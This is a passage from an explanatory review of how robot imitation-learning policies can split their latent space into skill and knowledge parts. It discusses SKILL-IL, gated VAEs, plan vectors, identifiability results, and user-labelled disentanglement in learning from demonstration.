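# Separating skill from task knowledge in the latent space of robot policies, and whether it makes them interpretable

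## Robot policies, latent spaces and the difference between skill and knowledge

A robot policy is a function that turns what a robot observes into what it does next. The input may be a camera image or a map, and the output is an action such as "move one step left" or "close the gripper". In most current systems the function is a neural network, which compresses the observation into a list of numbers called a latent representation, or latent. The network's later layers choose an action largely from those numbers. The numbers have no labels, so a person could not tell from reading them that the robot is about to drop a cup.

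One proposal for making latents more readable is to divide the latent vector into fixed parts and reserve each part for one kind of information. *SKILL-IL* (Bian, Mendez and Hadfield, 2022) uses two parts. One holds skill, meaning what a policy can carry from one environment to another, such as how to break a rock with a hammer. The other holds knowledge, meaning what the policy encodes about a particular environment, such as where the hammer lies. Earlier theory addresses whether such a division is possible and what it would require.

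### How a policy learns from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a demonstrator (a person, or a planning program) performs a task, and a recording of the performance supplies pairs of observations and actions. The policy assigns a probability to every action open to it. Training then adjusts the network's weights so that the demonstrator's action becomes more probable, which amounts to making this loss small:

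L = −log π(â | O)

Here O is the observation, â is the demonstrator's action, and π(â | O) is the probability the policy gives that action. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1. Bian and colleagues train with a loss of this form. Their policy also receives an encoding of the remaining part of the task, and their demonstrations come from a search program that looks for the best route through a simulated world.

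Latents are unreadable by default because the loss depends only on the actions. Suppose the layer after the latent z multiplies it by a matrix W. If we replace z with Az and W with WA⁻¹, where A is any invertible matrix, the product is WA⁻¹Az = Wz. The robot does the same thing in every situation and the loss is unchanged, but each number in the new latent may be a blend of all the old ones. Infinitely many networks therefore behave identically with quite different latents, and which one training reaches depends on accidents such as the random starting weights. The latent contains the information, but nothing ties that information to particular positions in the list of numbers.

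### Variational autoencoders

Many attempts to tidy up a latent start from the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced. A VAE consists of two networks. The encoder takes an observation x and outputs a probability distribution over latents, usually a bell curve with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each dimension. The program draws a sample from that distribution by computing z = μ + σε, where ε is random noise, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from the sample. Training maximises

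E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The reconstruction term, on the left, is high when the decoder can rebuild the observation from the sampled latent. The KL term, on the right, measures how far the encoder's distribution q(z | x) lies from the prior p(z), a fixed distribution that is normally a standard Gaussian in every dimension. Together the two terms give a lower bound on the log-probability the model assigns to the observation.

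The KL term penalises the encoder for passing information to the decoder. For one Gaussian dimension it equals ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²). If μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every observation, the penalty is zero, but the decoder receives only noise from that dimension. If the dimension encodes a precise, unusual value, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is about 3.8. Training therefore favours precise values only where they improve reconstruction enough to outweigh the penalty. Many variants multiply the KL term by a weight β, as *Gated Variational Autoencoders* (Vowels, Camgoz and Bowden, 2019) does in the design that SKILL-IL adapts. A larger β increases the penalty for the same information.

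Researchers hoped that under this pressure a VAE would find the separate causes behind the data and give each its own place in the latent, an outcome called disentanglement.

### One factor per dimension, or one group per part

Disentanglement has a strict form and a looser one, and the form determines how much a person could read from a latent even if disentanglement succeeds. *Block Disentanglement in CRL* (Acartürk, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) defines both. (CRL is causal representation learning, which tries to recover causally related variables from raw observations.) In elementwise disentanglement, each learned number is an invertible function of exactly one true factor, though the numbers may be in a different order from the factors. One number might then represent size and another colour. In block disentanglement, a set of learned numbers, taken together, is an invertible function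 of a set of true factors and doesn't depend on any factor outside that set.

Suppose the skill part of the latent vector has two numbers, and the skill has two components, the tool and the target. Elementwise disentanglement would put the tool in one number and the target in the other. Block disentanglement also allows each number to mix the two, for example as a sum and a difference or in a much more complicated way, as long as both components can be recovered from the pair. With such a mixture, a person would know which numbers encode the skill but couldn't interpret either one alone.

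The division into skill and knowledge is meant to achieve the looser form of separation. Vowels and colleagues state explicitly that blocks can separate from each other even when the factors inside a block stay mixed. *Multimodal LLMs under Pairwise Modalities* (2026), which studies models that combine several kinds of input, explains that separating a block into single dimensions requires an extra assumption, because every smooth, invertible remixing inside the block remains a valid solution. One such assumption is that the true factors interact as sparsely as possible.

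### What unlabelled data cannot settle

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that no method, including the VAE, is guaranteed to find the true factors from unlabelled data alone. Their theorem shows that for any two or more independent factors, infinitely many invertible functions mix them so that every output depends on every input, while the mixed variables keep exactly the same probability distribution as the originals.

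Two Gaussian factors are enough to see it. Let z₁ be the position of a hammer along a table and z₂ the position of a rock, each independent of the other with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

Both new variables have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly Gaussian variables zero covariance means independence. So u₁ and u₂ have the same joint distribution as z₁ and z₂, but they are completely entangled with them. If the hammer moves by one unit and the rock stays put, u₁ and u₂ both change by about 0.71. A decoder can rotate u₁ and u₂ back before it draws the table, and it will then produce every picture with the same probability as before, so more pictures would not help to tell the two descriptions apart.

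The rotated axes are also meaningful. Up to scale, u₂ is the difference between the hammer's position and the rock's, and a robot arm may need that difference more than it needs either position. The preference for z₁ and z₂ comes from the people who look at the latent.

The KL term does little to favour one set of axes over another, because a standard Gaussian prior has the same shape in every direction. The usual restriction that the encoder must treat its dimensions as uncorrelated can favour some axes, but this is a built-in assumption of the kind the theorem allows. Locatello and colleagues accept that the task may be possible in practice, since real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit, but they insist that such an assumption is necessary and must suit the data as well as the model. The theorem also covers distributions that are not rotationally symmetric,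 such as uniform ones, so the problem is not specific to Gaussians.

They then tested how much the assumptions in existing methods affected disentanglement. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE variants at six regularisation strengths on seven data sets, with 50 random seeds for each combination, and scored the results on six measures of disentanglement. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and method and regularisation strength together explained 59%. The random seed accounted for the rest, so two runs that differed only in their seed could score very differently.

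A user without labels also had no good way to tell a lucky run from an unlucky one. Settings chosen for their high score on one data set and measure did at least as well as a randomly chosen model in 80.7% of trials when the data set and measure stayed the same, but in only 54.9% when both changed. Higher-scoring latents also didn't reliably let a simple classifier learn from fewer examples. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reached the same conclusions with over 14,000 models and eight data sets. These results cover fairly simple image collections and methods that use no labels, and neither the classifiers nor the scores could test whether the latents were interpretable.

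### What hints can settle

Weak supervision gives hints about how examples relate without labelling the factors. For example, a researcher might know only that two photographs show the same room.

In theory, a small hint can be enough. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) considers pairs of images in which some factors change and the rest keep their values. It assumes that the factors are independent, that different pairs share different factors, and that the learner knows how many factors changed, but not which. Under these assumptions, any model that reproduces the distribution of pairs must put one factor in each dimension. In the table example, if one factor changes per pair, some pairs differ only in the position of the hammer. A model on the rotated axes that may change only one of its numbers per pair can't reproduce these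 pairs, because changing either number moves both the hammer and the rock by equal amounts, in the same direction or in opposite directions. In practice, the method compares the encodings of the two images dimension by dimension, treats the dimensions that differ least as shared, and averages them. It reliably learned disentangled latents in tests with over 15,000 models on five data sets, one of which consisted of real images of a robotic platform.

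*Weakly Supervised Disentanglement with Guarantees* (Shu, Chen and colleagues, 2019) helps identify what kind of supervision to collect for a latent divided into a skill part and a knowledge part. It breaks disentanglement into consistency and restrictiveness. The skill part is consistent if holding it fixed keeps the skill fixed, however the rest of the latent changes. It is restrictive if changing it alone changes only the skill. Neither property implies the other. Training on pairs of examples that share a skill guarantees that the skill part is consistent, but if those are the only pairs, it could also encode the layout of the room. Adding pairs that share an environment prevents this, because they make the knowledge part consistent, which is logically equivalent to making the skill part restrictive.

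The guarantee applies to learners that match the distribution of generated pairs to the distribution of real ones. It does not automatically apply to a policy that learns in some other way. Shu and colleagues trained 864 models, each with supervision for only one of the two properties on a single factor, and found that scores for the two were still strongly correlated. They attribute this to the networks' biases and suspect that it led earlier researchers to overestimate what the supervision guarantees.

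Factors in the real world also depend on one another. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (2021), von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues divided the factors into content, which stays the same across a pair, and style, which may change. They proved that a learner can recover the content as a block, up to an invertible function, even if content influences style. In a simulation with five content and five style variables, they tried to predict both groups from the learned content part. When the groups were independent and every style variable changed across the pair, the content part explained 7% of the variation in style. When style depended on content, the content part explained 80% of the variation in style and still explained 99% of the variation in content.

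If content helps determine style, a part that contains only content will still predict style well, so the 80% doesn't necessarily mean that style has leaked into that part. The same applies to robots when tasks and places are correlated. A latent that encodes only "bake bread" still allows a good guess that the robot is in a kitchen. If the environment can be predicted from the skill part, that is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it seems, unless the experimenter varied tasks and environments independently.

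Later work has widened the range of usable hints. *Multi-View Causal Representation Learning with Partial Observability* (2023) extends the result to several blocks, each shared by a different subset of views. It also treats the changing variables as potentially interesting, which suits a robot that needs both its skill and its knowledge. Acartürk and colleagues replace pairs with interventions, which change the mechanisms behind some of the variables. Recovering single variables has generally required strong assumptions, such as interventions that each affect exactly one variable. To recover a block, it is enough that the interventions jointly cover every direction within it and that no variable in the block has a cause outside it. They tested the idea by estimating a simulated robot's pose from images, in conditions that broke several further assumptions, and the learned block kept significant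 information about the variables it was meant to hold.

The proof by von Kügelgen and colleagues that applies to VAE-like models assumes unlimited data, known sizes for the two groups, and observations from which every factor could in principle be worked out. A hammer in a closed drawer violates the last assumption. Still, the theory supports separating the latent space into blocks more than it supports interpreting every dimension, because with the right pairs, training can be designed to achieve that separation.

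### Skill and knowledge

Bian and colleagues base their split between skill and knowledge on a distinction in human memory. They use "skill" for procedural memory, which is memory for how to do something. They use "knowledge" for declarative memory, which is memory for facts, but they narrow it to facts about the agent's environment. Driving to work, for example, takes the skill of driving and knowledge of the route. Someone who can cycle to work and drive to the store can also cycle to the store and drive to work without further practice.

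One attraction of separating skill from knowledge is that a robot would have less to learn. Ten skills and ten environments make a hundred combinations, and a policy that treats each combination as a separate problem needs experience of all of them. If skills and environments can be learned separately, there are only twenty things to learn. The hints might come from a simulator, which can easily stage the same task in two places or two tasks in the same place. The analysis of consistency and restrictiveness requires both kinds of pair.

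The comparison with memory is better taken as inspiration than as evidence. The works SKILL-IL cites for the terms come from research on education and from the theory of knowledge, and the division between skill and knowledge need not be the same in a robot as in a person. A psychologist would presumably class the fact that hammers break rocks as declarative memory. But it is true in every environment, so it belongs with skill if skill is whatever carries over. In SKILL-IL, the grouping of the training examples settles such cases. Skill is whatever two episodes with the same tasks in different environments have in common, whether or not anyone would ordinarily call it a skill.

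### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Bian and colleagues claim, as one of their contributions, a more human-interpretable latent space that people can decode and visualise. "Interpretable" can mean at least four things here, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that information can be read out of the latent. To test this, a researcher freezes the policy and trains either a probe, a small classifier that predicts some fact from the latent, or a part decoder, a network that rebuilds the observation from one part of the latent alone. If a decoder given only the knowledge part draws a map with the hammer in the correct corner, that part contains the hammer's position. This doesn't show that the robot uses the position, because the policy in SKILL-IL also receives the current observation by a separate route and could get the hammer's position from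 there.

Predicting behaviour is a different task, which requires the latent to support correct forecasts of what the robot will do, preferably in situations other than those used to derive the forecasting rule. A second network might make these forecasts very well while being as opaque as the policy itself. The robot would then be predictable, but people still wouldn't understand why it acts as it does.

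A third meaning is control, the ability to change the robot's behaviour as intended by altering the latent. A researcher can test this by overwriting the part of the latent that encodes the hammer's position, then checking whether the robot walks to the new position and still swings the hammer properly there. This test gives better evidence than a probe does that the policy relies on the information. However, an edit can also push the network into a state it never reaches in normal operation, where its reaction may reveal little about how it usually works.

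Finally, a person may understand the policy. An operator who has seen the decoded map might be able to explain why the robot turned left, or correctly predict what it would do if the hammer were missing. Clean probes and successful edits may make this easier, but an operator can still misread an accurate map or trust it too much, and detecting these errors requires a study with people.

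## The case for training a policy with separate skill and knowledge parts

Nearly every task needs both skill and knowledge, yet a robot can keep either one while the other changes. Bian and colleagues want robots to take advantage of this, instead of practising every combination or training each skill until it works in any environment. If the policy's latent stored skill and knowledge separately, an episode of bread-making in one kitchen could improve both the robot's bread-making in every kitchen and its map of that kitchen for every other task.

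The division should also make the policy easier to inspect. Training assigns facts such as the hammer's position to the knowledge part, so an investigator knows which part to decode to find them.

Bian's doctoral thesis, *Multi-Task Autonomy For Robotics* (2022), describes SKILL-IL at greater length and adds some background. Psychologists who compared people with and without amnesia found that memory for procedures and memory for facts are at least partly separable. Bian's earlier navigation policy, which blended several expert sub-networks to steer a robot through different rooms, often worked best with fewer sub-networks than rooms. Bian suspects that similar rooms were sharing skill and knowledge. That is a reasonable guess, but it doesn't show that skill and knowledge were separable inside the network.

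The argument also depends on skill and knowledge varying independently, which they do only partly. Bian notes that nobody would set the task of building a house in a world without wood or tools, so the contents of the map hint at the task. The map also changes while the robot works, because trees fall and tools move. Bian concedes that it is debatable how completely the two can be separated, although SKILL-IL's strict division of the latent assumes complete separation.

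### How a gated VAE fills its parts

SKILL-IL takes its method for filling the two parts from the gated VAE of Vowels and colleagues. They found it odd that earlier researchers on disentanglement judged a latent by whether it separated the factors they had in mind, such as size and position, but gave the network no information about those factors during training. A gated VAE receives this information through the choice of training images.

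An ordinary VAE learns to rebuild its input. A gated VAE takes in one image and learns to produce a different one that shares some of its factors. Suppose the images show simple shapes and the latent has a size part and a position part. A training step for the size part goes like this:

1. The program picks an input, say a small heart on the left, and a target of the same size, say a small square on the right.
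2. The encoder turns the heart into a complete latent, and the decoder uses all of it to draw a picture. The KL term also covers the whole latent.
3. The program compares the picture with the square and works out how to change the weights to reduce the error.
4. Gradient masking lets this correction pass back through the size part and blocks it at the position part.

The next step might use two shapes that share a position, in which case the program masks the size part.

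The method works because the heart's position doesn't help predict the square's position. The heart's size is the only information about it that reduces the error, and the KL term penalises the encoder for passing on the rest. Without the mask, the same step would also train the position part to drop the position, because it was useless for this pair. The mask prevents size pairs from erasing what the encoder has learned from position pairs.

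The decoder receives the same latent whether the target shares the heart's size or its position, so at best it can output an average over both sets of targets, which will look blurred. For users who want good reconstructions, Vowels and colleagues suggest freezing the encoder afterwards and training the decoder alone on identical inputs and targets.

### Tests on shapes and faces

Vowels and colleagues first tested gating on dSprites, a set of 737,280 small images of white shapes on a black background. The images differ only in five factors: shape, size, rotation, horizontal position and vertical position. The latent space had eight dimensions, split into four parts of two, and the two position factors shared a part. The program used the true labels to choose pairs but did not give the labels to the network.

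To score a latent, the researchers trained a regressor (a simple predictor) to recover each true factor from it, and recorded how much the regressor relied on each dimension. The disentanglement of dimension i is

Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ)

where Pᵢ lists the shares of the dimension's importance that go to each of the five factors, and H is the entropy of those shares with logarithms to base 5. A dimension that helps to predict only size scores 1, and one that helps equally with all five factors scores 0. An even split between two factors gives about 0.57, and an even split among four gives about 0.14. A second score, completeness, is high when a single dimension is enough to predict a factor. The third measure is the regressor's prediction error, which should be low.

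Vowels and colleagues applied gating to three kinds of VAE and averaged over ten runs. With a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) as the regressor, the scores changed as follows:

| Model | Disentanglement, ungated → gated | Completeness, ungated → gated | Prediction error, ungated → gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.17 → 0.63 | 0.24 → 0.67 | 0.46 → 0.26 |
| InfoVAE | 0.11 → 0.63 | 0.14 → 0.65 | 0.48 → 0.24 |
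| DIP-VAE-II | 0.20 → 0.49 | 0.35 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.39 |

The typical dimension of the β-VAE thus went from encoding about four factors equally to being slightly more specialized than an even split between two. With a linear regressor, disentanglement also rose for all three models, though the completeness of DIP-VAE-II fell very slightly. These gains are large, but the ordinary VAEs had no hints, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the gating mask from that of the hints.

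Four of the five factors consistently ended up in their intended parts of the latent, but rotation did not. The random forest's error for rotation in the β-VAE was 0.96 without gating and 0.99 with it, on a scale where values near 1 mean that the regressor learned almost nothing. After further training, however, the decoder drew the shapes at the correct angle, so the latent did contain the rotation, in a form that the regressors couldn't use. The researchers suggest that rotation affects fewer pixels than the other factors, so training puts less pressure on the network to encode it clearly. When a probe fails to find information in a robot's latent, the information may therefore still be there.

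In the second test, the researchers tried to separate head pose from facial expression in CelebA, a collection of 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people. The photographs had no true labels for pose or expression, so the researchers used face-analysis software to estimate both, then grouped the photographs into 2,500 pose clusters and 4,000 expression clusters. Two photographs from the same cluster formed a pair. The pose part had 6 dimensions and the expression part 18.

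This time they judged the result by eye, changing one dimension at a time and looking at the faces the decoder generated. Changing the expression part did not affect pose, but one dimension of the pose part also affected expression. The expression part also encoded skin colour and gender, which the researchers had not intended. So a part's name describes what the researchers meant the pairs to share, but the part may also encode other things. The test is still encouraging for robotics, where accurate labels are scarce, because rough clusters were enough to produce a visible separation.

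### Plans that add and subtract

A gated VAE encodes pictures, but a robot also needs an encoding of its task. For this, SKILL-IL borrows compositional plan vectors, which *Plan Arithmetic* (Devin, Geng and colleagues, 2019) introduced. In that paper, a robot watches one reference demonstration of a task and must then perform the same task, possibly from a different starting arrangement. An encoder g turns the first and last images of a trajectory (the sequence of states the robot passes through) into a vector. The aim is for the vector of a whole task to equal the sum of the vectors of its subtasks.

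Suppose the vector for chopping down a tree is (2, 0, 1) and the vector for making bread is (0, 1, 3). A reference demonstration of both tasks should then have the vector

v = (2, 0, 1) + (0, 1, 3) = (2, 1, 4)

Once the robot has chopped down the tree, its own progress has the vector u = (2, 0, 1). What remains is

v − u = (2, 1, 4) − (2, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 3)

which is the vector for making bread. The policy chooses its action from this difference and the current image:

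π(aₜ | oₜ, g(o₀ʳᵉᶠ, o_Tʳᵉᶠ) − g(o₀, oₜ))

If the robot had made the bread first, the remainder would be (2, 0, 1), the vector for chopping. Addition gives the same result in either order, so the plan vector can't record which subtask comes first. When the order matters, the policy has to infer it from the image. For example, it must learn that it can't build a house before there are logs.

Nobody chooses these numbers by hand. The policy always receives a difference, so training favours vectors whose differences are useful. Devin and colleagues add two losses to strengthen the effect, both of the form

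max(‖a − p‖ − ‖a − n‖ + 1, 0)

which is zero once a is closer to p than to n by at least 1. In the homomorphism loss, a is the sum of the vectors for two halves of a trajectory, p is the vector for the whole trajectory, and n is the vector for an unrelated one. Say the halves add up to (2.3, 0.9, 4.1) when the whole is (2, 1, 4). The distance between them is about 0.33. If the unrelated trajectory is 2.5 away, the loss is zero, but if it is only 1.1 away, the loss is about 0.2 and training will pull the halves and the whole closer together. The pair loss does the same for two trajectories that perform the same task, so that the vector depends on what the robot does and less on what the scene looks like.

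The main test was in a crafting world, a two-dimensional grid where the robot uses tools to chop trees, break rocks, build houses and make bread. After training on tasks of up to four skills, the robot completed 73% of four-skill tasks, 40% of eight-skill tasks and 28% of sixteen-skill tasks. Devin and colleagues also added the vectors of two separate one-skill demonstrations and gave the policy the sum, an input it had not received in training. The policy completed both tasks 76% of the time, compared with 60% for a policy with the same two losses but no subtraction.

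Success also depended on the losses. With the subtraction and the pair loss but no homomorphism loss, success on the summed tasks fell to 2%, below the 31% that the policy achieved with neither loss. In a simulated three-dimensional world where an arm moves coloured cubes, the full method completed 56% of summed tasks, compared with 54% when it imitated a two-skill demonstration directly. These results support the idea that arithmetic on latents can be useful if the training enforces it. They don't test whether the latent separates skill from environment, and the pair loss discourages the encoder from keeping any information about the environment.

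### How SKILL-IL combines the two methods

SKILL-IL uses the plan vector as its latent and splits it using the gated VAE's method. The encoder is a four-layer convolutional network. It takes one image from the beginning of a trajectory and one from the end, and produces a mean and a variance for each dimension of the latent. The same encoder processes the reference demonstration and the robot's own progress. According to Bian's thesis, the encoder branches at its last layer into a skill part and a knowledge part, which are the same size except in one set of tests.

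The program subtracts the progress latent from the reference latent and passes the whole difference, both the skill and knowledge parts, to a five-layer policy network. The policy also receives the current image, encoded by a separate network. A decoder reconstructs the image pairs from the latents. The subtraction and the input from the current image come from Devin and colleagues. The decoder, the split into skill and knowledge, and the masking are additions.

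Bian and colleagues illustrate the training data with three episodes in the crafting world. In the original episode, the robot picks up a hammer and breaks a rock. The knowledge episode takes place on the same map, but the task is to pick up wheat and make bread. The skill episode has a new map, where the robot again uses a hammer to break a rock. The program pairs the original with one of the others and decides from the pairing which part may learn. If uˢ is the skill part, uᵏ is the knowledge part and ⌊ ⌋ marks a part whose gradient the program blocks, the masking rule is:

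- same tasks, different map (skill mode): u = [uˢ, ⌊uᵏ⌋]
- same map, different tasks (knowledge mode): u = [⌊uˢ⌋, uᵏ]
- same tasks and same map: u = [uˢ, uᵏ]

When the program pairs the two hammer episodes, the hammers and rocks are in different places, so the skill part can usefully encode only the task the episodes share. When it pairs the hammer episode with the bread episode that shares its map, only the knowledge part learns from the pair. SKILL-IL therefore uses both types of pair that Shu and colleagues call for in their analysis, though their guarantee doesn't cover its training method.

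Training requires little supervision, only labels showing which episodes share a map or a list of tasks. But someone would have to add those labels to recordings from real homes, and the recordings might include few cases of different people doing the same task in the same kitchen.

The mask also separates the skill and knowledge branches only partially, because they share every encoder layer except the last. A skill pair can't change the knowledge branch directly, but it changes the shared layers and therefore the knowledge branch's output.

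A more serious difficulty is that plan-vector arithmetic doesn't suit maps. Suppose the knowledge part holds the same code k for a map throughout an episode. If the vectors for the two halves of the episode must add up to the vector for the whole, then k + k = k, which is true only if k is zero. Subtraction also fails when the robot's reference demonstration comes from the map it is working on, because k − k = 0 and the policy never receives the code for the map. A knowledge part that recorded only changes, such as a felled tree, would add up correctly, but someone who wanted to know where the hammer was would also need the unchanging features.

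Training only approximates these sums, so the result may be a compromise. Bian and colleagues report that a decoder could redraw the map from the knowledge part alone, which suggests that the code for the map isn't zero.

### The losses as published

The total loss that Bian and colleagues print is

L = L_G + L_R

L_R is the sum of two terms taken from plan vectors. The first pushes the latents for the completed and remaining portions of a task to add up to the latent for the whole task, and the second pushes the latent for the robot's trajectory to be similar to the reference's. Devin and colleagues compare each match with an unrelated trajectory, but the formulas in SKILL-IL contain only the latents that should match. An encoder that produced zeros for every trajectory would perfectly satisfy both terms as written, and only the rest of the loss would prevent this.

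L_G combines the policy loss Lₐ, which measures how well the robot predicts the demonstrator's actions, with the reconstruction loss L_δ. The constants α and β set their usual weights. A small constant ε reduces the weight of whichever loss matters less for the current pair, or at least that is the intention. The published formula doesn't match the explanation that accompanies it:

| Training pair | Formula as printed | Formula that fits the explanation |
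|---|---|---|
| Same tasks, different map (skill mode) | εαLₐ + βL_δ | αLₐ + εβL_δ |
| Same map, different tasks (knowledge mode) | αLₐ + εβL_δ | εαLₐ + βL_δ |
| Same tasks and same map | αLₐ + βL_δ | αLₐ + βL_δ |

Bian and colleagues explain that in skill mode the robot should predict the correct action, while reconstruction matters less because the map has changed. In knowledge mode, they want to emphasise reconstruction. The thesis adds a further reason for this, which is that in knowledge mode the robot still has to perform the original task although the demonstration shows a different one. A robot that should be breaking a rock after watching someone make bread will predict actions badly, however well it has encoded the map, so the policy loss rises sharply. Bian warns that this could damage the knowledge part, yet the thesis gives the same formula as the paper.

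With α = β = 1, ε = 0.1, a policy loss of 1 and a reconstruction loss of 5, the printed formula gives a total of 0.1 + 5 = 5.1 in skill mode, and the policy loss makes up 2% of it. The formula that fits the explanation gives 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the policy loss makes up 67%. Because of the mask, the printed version would also train the skill part mostly to redraw an unfamiliar map and the knowledge part mostly to predict actions, roughly the reverse of their intended roles.

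Most likely, someone swapped two lines when writing the formula, and the code does what the explanation describes. A probe by Bian and colleagues recovered the task far more accurately from the skill part than from the knowledge part. That result fits this reading, although the choice of pairs could have produced the same pattern without the weights contributing. Anyone who rebuilt the system from the formula alone might get a different policy.

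It is also unclear how far SKILL-IL is a variational autoencoder. The paper describes an encoder that outputs means and variances, but its reconstruction loss is the absolute difference between the decoder's picture and the target, counting only non-zero pixels, and the total loss contains no KL term. ("KL" in one of the paper's tables stands for a larger knowledge part.) In the thesis, Bian names β-VAE as the basis of the design and redefines L_δ to include a KL term. Training should maximise the new expression but minimise the total loss, so the working version presumably has the opposite sign.

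The KL term matters because the training pairs alone don't keep unwanted information out. In skill mode, the old map doesn't help produce the new one, so storing it in the skill part doesn't reduce the loss, but without a KL term it doesn't increase the loss either, and traces of the map can remain there. The best-performing versions of SKILL-IL also replace the random sample from the latent distribution with its mean, which removes noise that would otherwise obscure these traces. If the paper's formula is complete, these versions are ordinary autoencoders with masked gradients and have less protection against leakage than a gated VAE.

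### What came after SKILL-IL

Bian, Mendez and Hadfield followed SKILL-IL with a system called CASE, presented in *Generalizing to New Tasks via One-Shot Compositional Subgoals* (2022). SKILL-IL had performed poorly on long sequences of tasks, and Bian wanted to make better use of the arithmetic in the latent space. The first idea was to require that, for any three moments a < c < b in an episode, the vector from a to b equal the vector from a to c plus the vector from c to b. An episode with 100 states has 161,700 such triples, and enforcing the rule for all of them required too much computation.

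CASE instead recalculates a subgoal at every step. It picks a point slightly ahead in the reference demonstration, four steps in most of the experiments, and uses vector arithmetic to direct the robot towards the equivalent point in its own environment. CASE thus extends the half of SKILL-IL that came from plan vectors. Bian does not claim the separation of skill from knowledge as one of its contributions.

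Other researchers have also shown limited interest in the split. The University of Surrey's page *Dr Xihan Bian* lists only one paper after SKILL-IL, which is CASE, presented at a conference in 2024. An undated library record for SKILL-IL shows four citations. Few papers from 2025 and 2026 seem to divide a policy's latent space into skill and knowledge, though several pursue related separations.

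*TransMASK* (2026) distinguishes the features of a scene that matter for the task from nuisance variables that the expert ignores, and trains the latent to stay the same when the nuisance variables change. This differs from SKILL-IL's division between skill and knowledge. SKILL-IL counts a hammer's position as knowledge, but that position isn't a nuisance variable for a robot that has to pick the hammer up. TransMASK also tries to remove the irrelevant information, whereas SKILL-IL keeps information about the whole environment, including items that the current task doesn't require.

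Two papers from 2025 focus on behaviour. *Imitation Learning Based on Disentangled Representation Learning of Behavioral Characteristics* applies disentanglement to the characteristics of the robot's behaviour. *Learning Semantic Atomic Skills for Multi-Task Robotic Manipulation* cuts demonstrations into short skills, using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to decide where one skill ends and the next begins. According to the paper, earlier methods that derive skills from language fail to keep the behaviours of different tasks apart, and methods that learn a fixed set of discrete skills produce unclear boundaries because segments of motion overlap.

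## The case for letting user labels or recurring motions define the parts

Bian and colleagues decided before training that SKILL-IL's latent should have a skill part and a knowledge part. Someone who works beside a robot may want to know other things, such as how hard the robot is about to press or on which side it will overtake. Some researchers therefore ask users which properties matter to them, and train the latent to give each property a fixed place. Others use an algorithm to look for patterns that recur in the demonstrations, and a person then works out what they mean.

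### A place for each of the user's words

A VAE trained without labels mostly encodes whatever explains the visible variation in its images, which may not be what matters for the task. Hristov, Lascarides and Ramamoorthy (2018), in *Interpretable Latent Spaces for Learning from Demonstration*, give this as a reason to start from the user's vocabulary. A robot that sorts toys by colour needs a latent that represents colour, even if the toys' positions account for more of the changing pixels. Starting from the vocabulary also lets two users with different words get different latents from the same data.

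Their method sorts the words into groups of mutually exclusive labels, such as colours and shapes. It reserves one dimension of the latent for each group and attaches a small linear classifier to that dimension. The colour classifier receives only the colour dimension, so the encoder can reduce the classification error only by putting colour there. Spare dimensions hold whatever else the decoder needs to redraw the image, such as the object's position. The method therefore attempts elementwise disentanglement of the named properties, which is stricter than the separation into blocks that SKILL-IL attempts.

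In one test, a person sorted juggling balls and orbs by type and colour, while an eye tracker helped link the spoken labels to the objects. The system then fitted a bell curve to each label along its dimension and placed an extra curve midway between each pair of neighbours. It treated any object closest to a midway curve as unknown. This was meant to let the robot report, in terms the user would understand, that it didn't recognise a feature such as the colour of a new object.

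*Disentangled Relational Representations for Explaining and Learning from Demonstration* (Hristov, Angelov and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea from single objects to relations between two objects, such as left or right, on or off, and in or out. Each group of relations again has its own dimension. When a demonstrator moves one object around another, the latent traces a path, which the system translates into a plan in the user's words. The system drops any step that doesn't appear in all the demonstrations, because someone who moves a cup from left to right might happen to pass behind a bowl on the way.

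In tests in a simulated world of blocks, the full version of the system correctly identified which object was moving at each moment 76% to 91% of the time for five of the six groups of relations. For the sixth group, "in" and "out", it was right only 56% of the time, and 90% of the object pairs in that group had no label.

### Pressing softly, to the left of the cube

The latents in these two papers describe objects. *Learning from Demonstration with Weakly Supervised Disentanglement* (Hristov and Ramamoorthy, 2020) applied the same idea to the robot's motion. A person used a virtual-reality headset and controller to make a PR2 robot press on a table that held a red cube. Each of the 100 demonstrations consisted of a picture of the table at the start and the angles and efforts (roughly, turning forces) of seven arm joints over time.

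The demonstrator gave each demonstration one of ten labels. Four labels described the place relative to the cube (left, right, front, behind), and six described the manner (soft or hard, short or long, fast or slow). Hristov and Ramamoorthy chose to use only one label per demonstration because they think people teach this way. Someone who says "this is how you press softly" may also press slowly without thinking about speed.

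The model is a conditional VAE, in which both the encoder and the decoder receive the picture as an extra input. Its latent c has eight dimensions. Two encode the place, one each encodes force, duration and speed, and three are spare. Training minimises

L = α · MSE + β · KL(q(c | x, I) ‖ p(c)) + γ · Σⱼ 1[yⱼ known] · H(cⱼwⱼ, yⱼ)

where x is the motion, I is the picture, and MSE is the mean squared error of the rebuilt motion. H is the cross-entropy between the label yⱼ and the prediction that the classifier with weights wⱼ makes from dimension cⱼ alone. The factor 1[yⱼ known] is 1 if the demonstration has a label from group j and 0 otherwise. The weights were α = 1, β = 0.1 and γ = 10.

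If the demonstrator labels a press "soft" and the force classifier gives that label a probability of 0.9, the cross-entropy is −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.11, which adds about 1.1 to the loss after weighting. The duration and speed classifiers add nothing because the demonstration has no duration or speed labels. The demonstration still affects all eight dimensions through the MSE and KL terms. The classifiers allow the encoder to store a second copy of the force in a spare dimension, but the KL term penalizes this.

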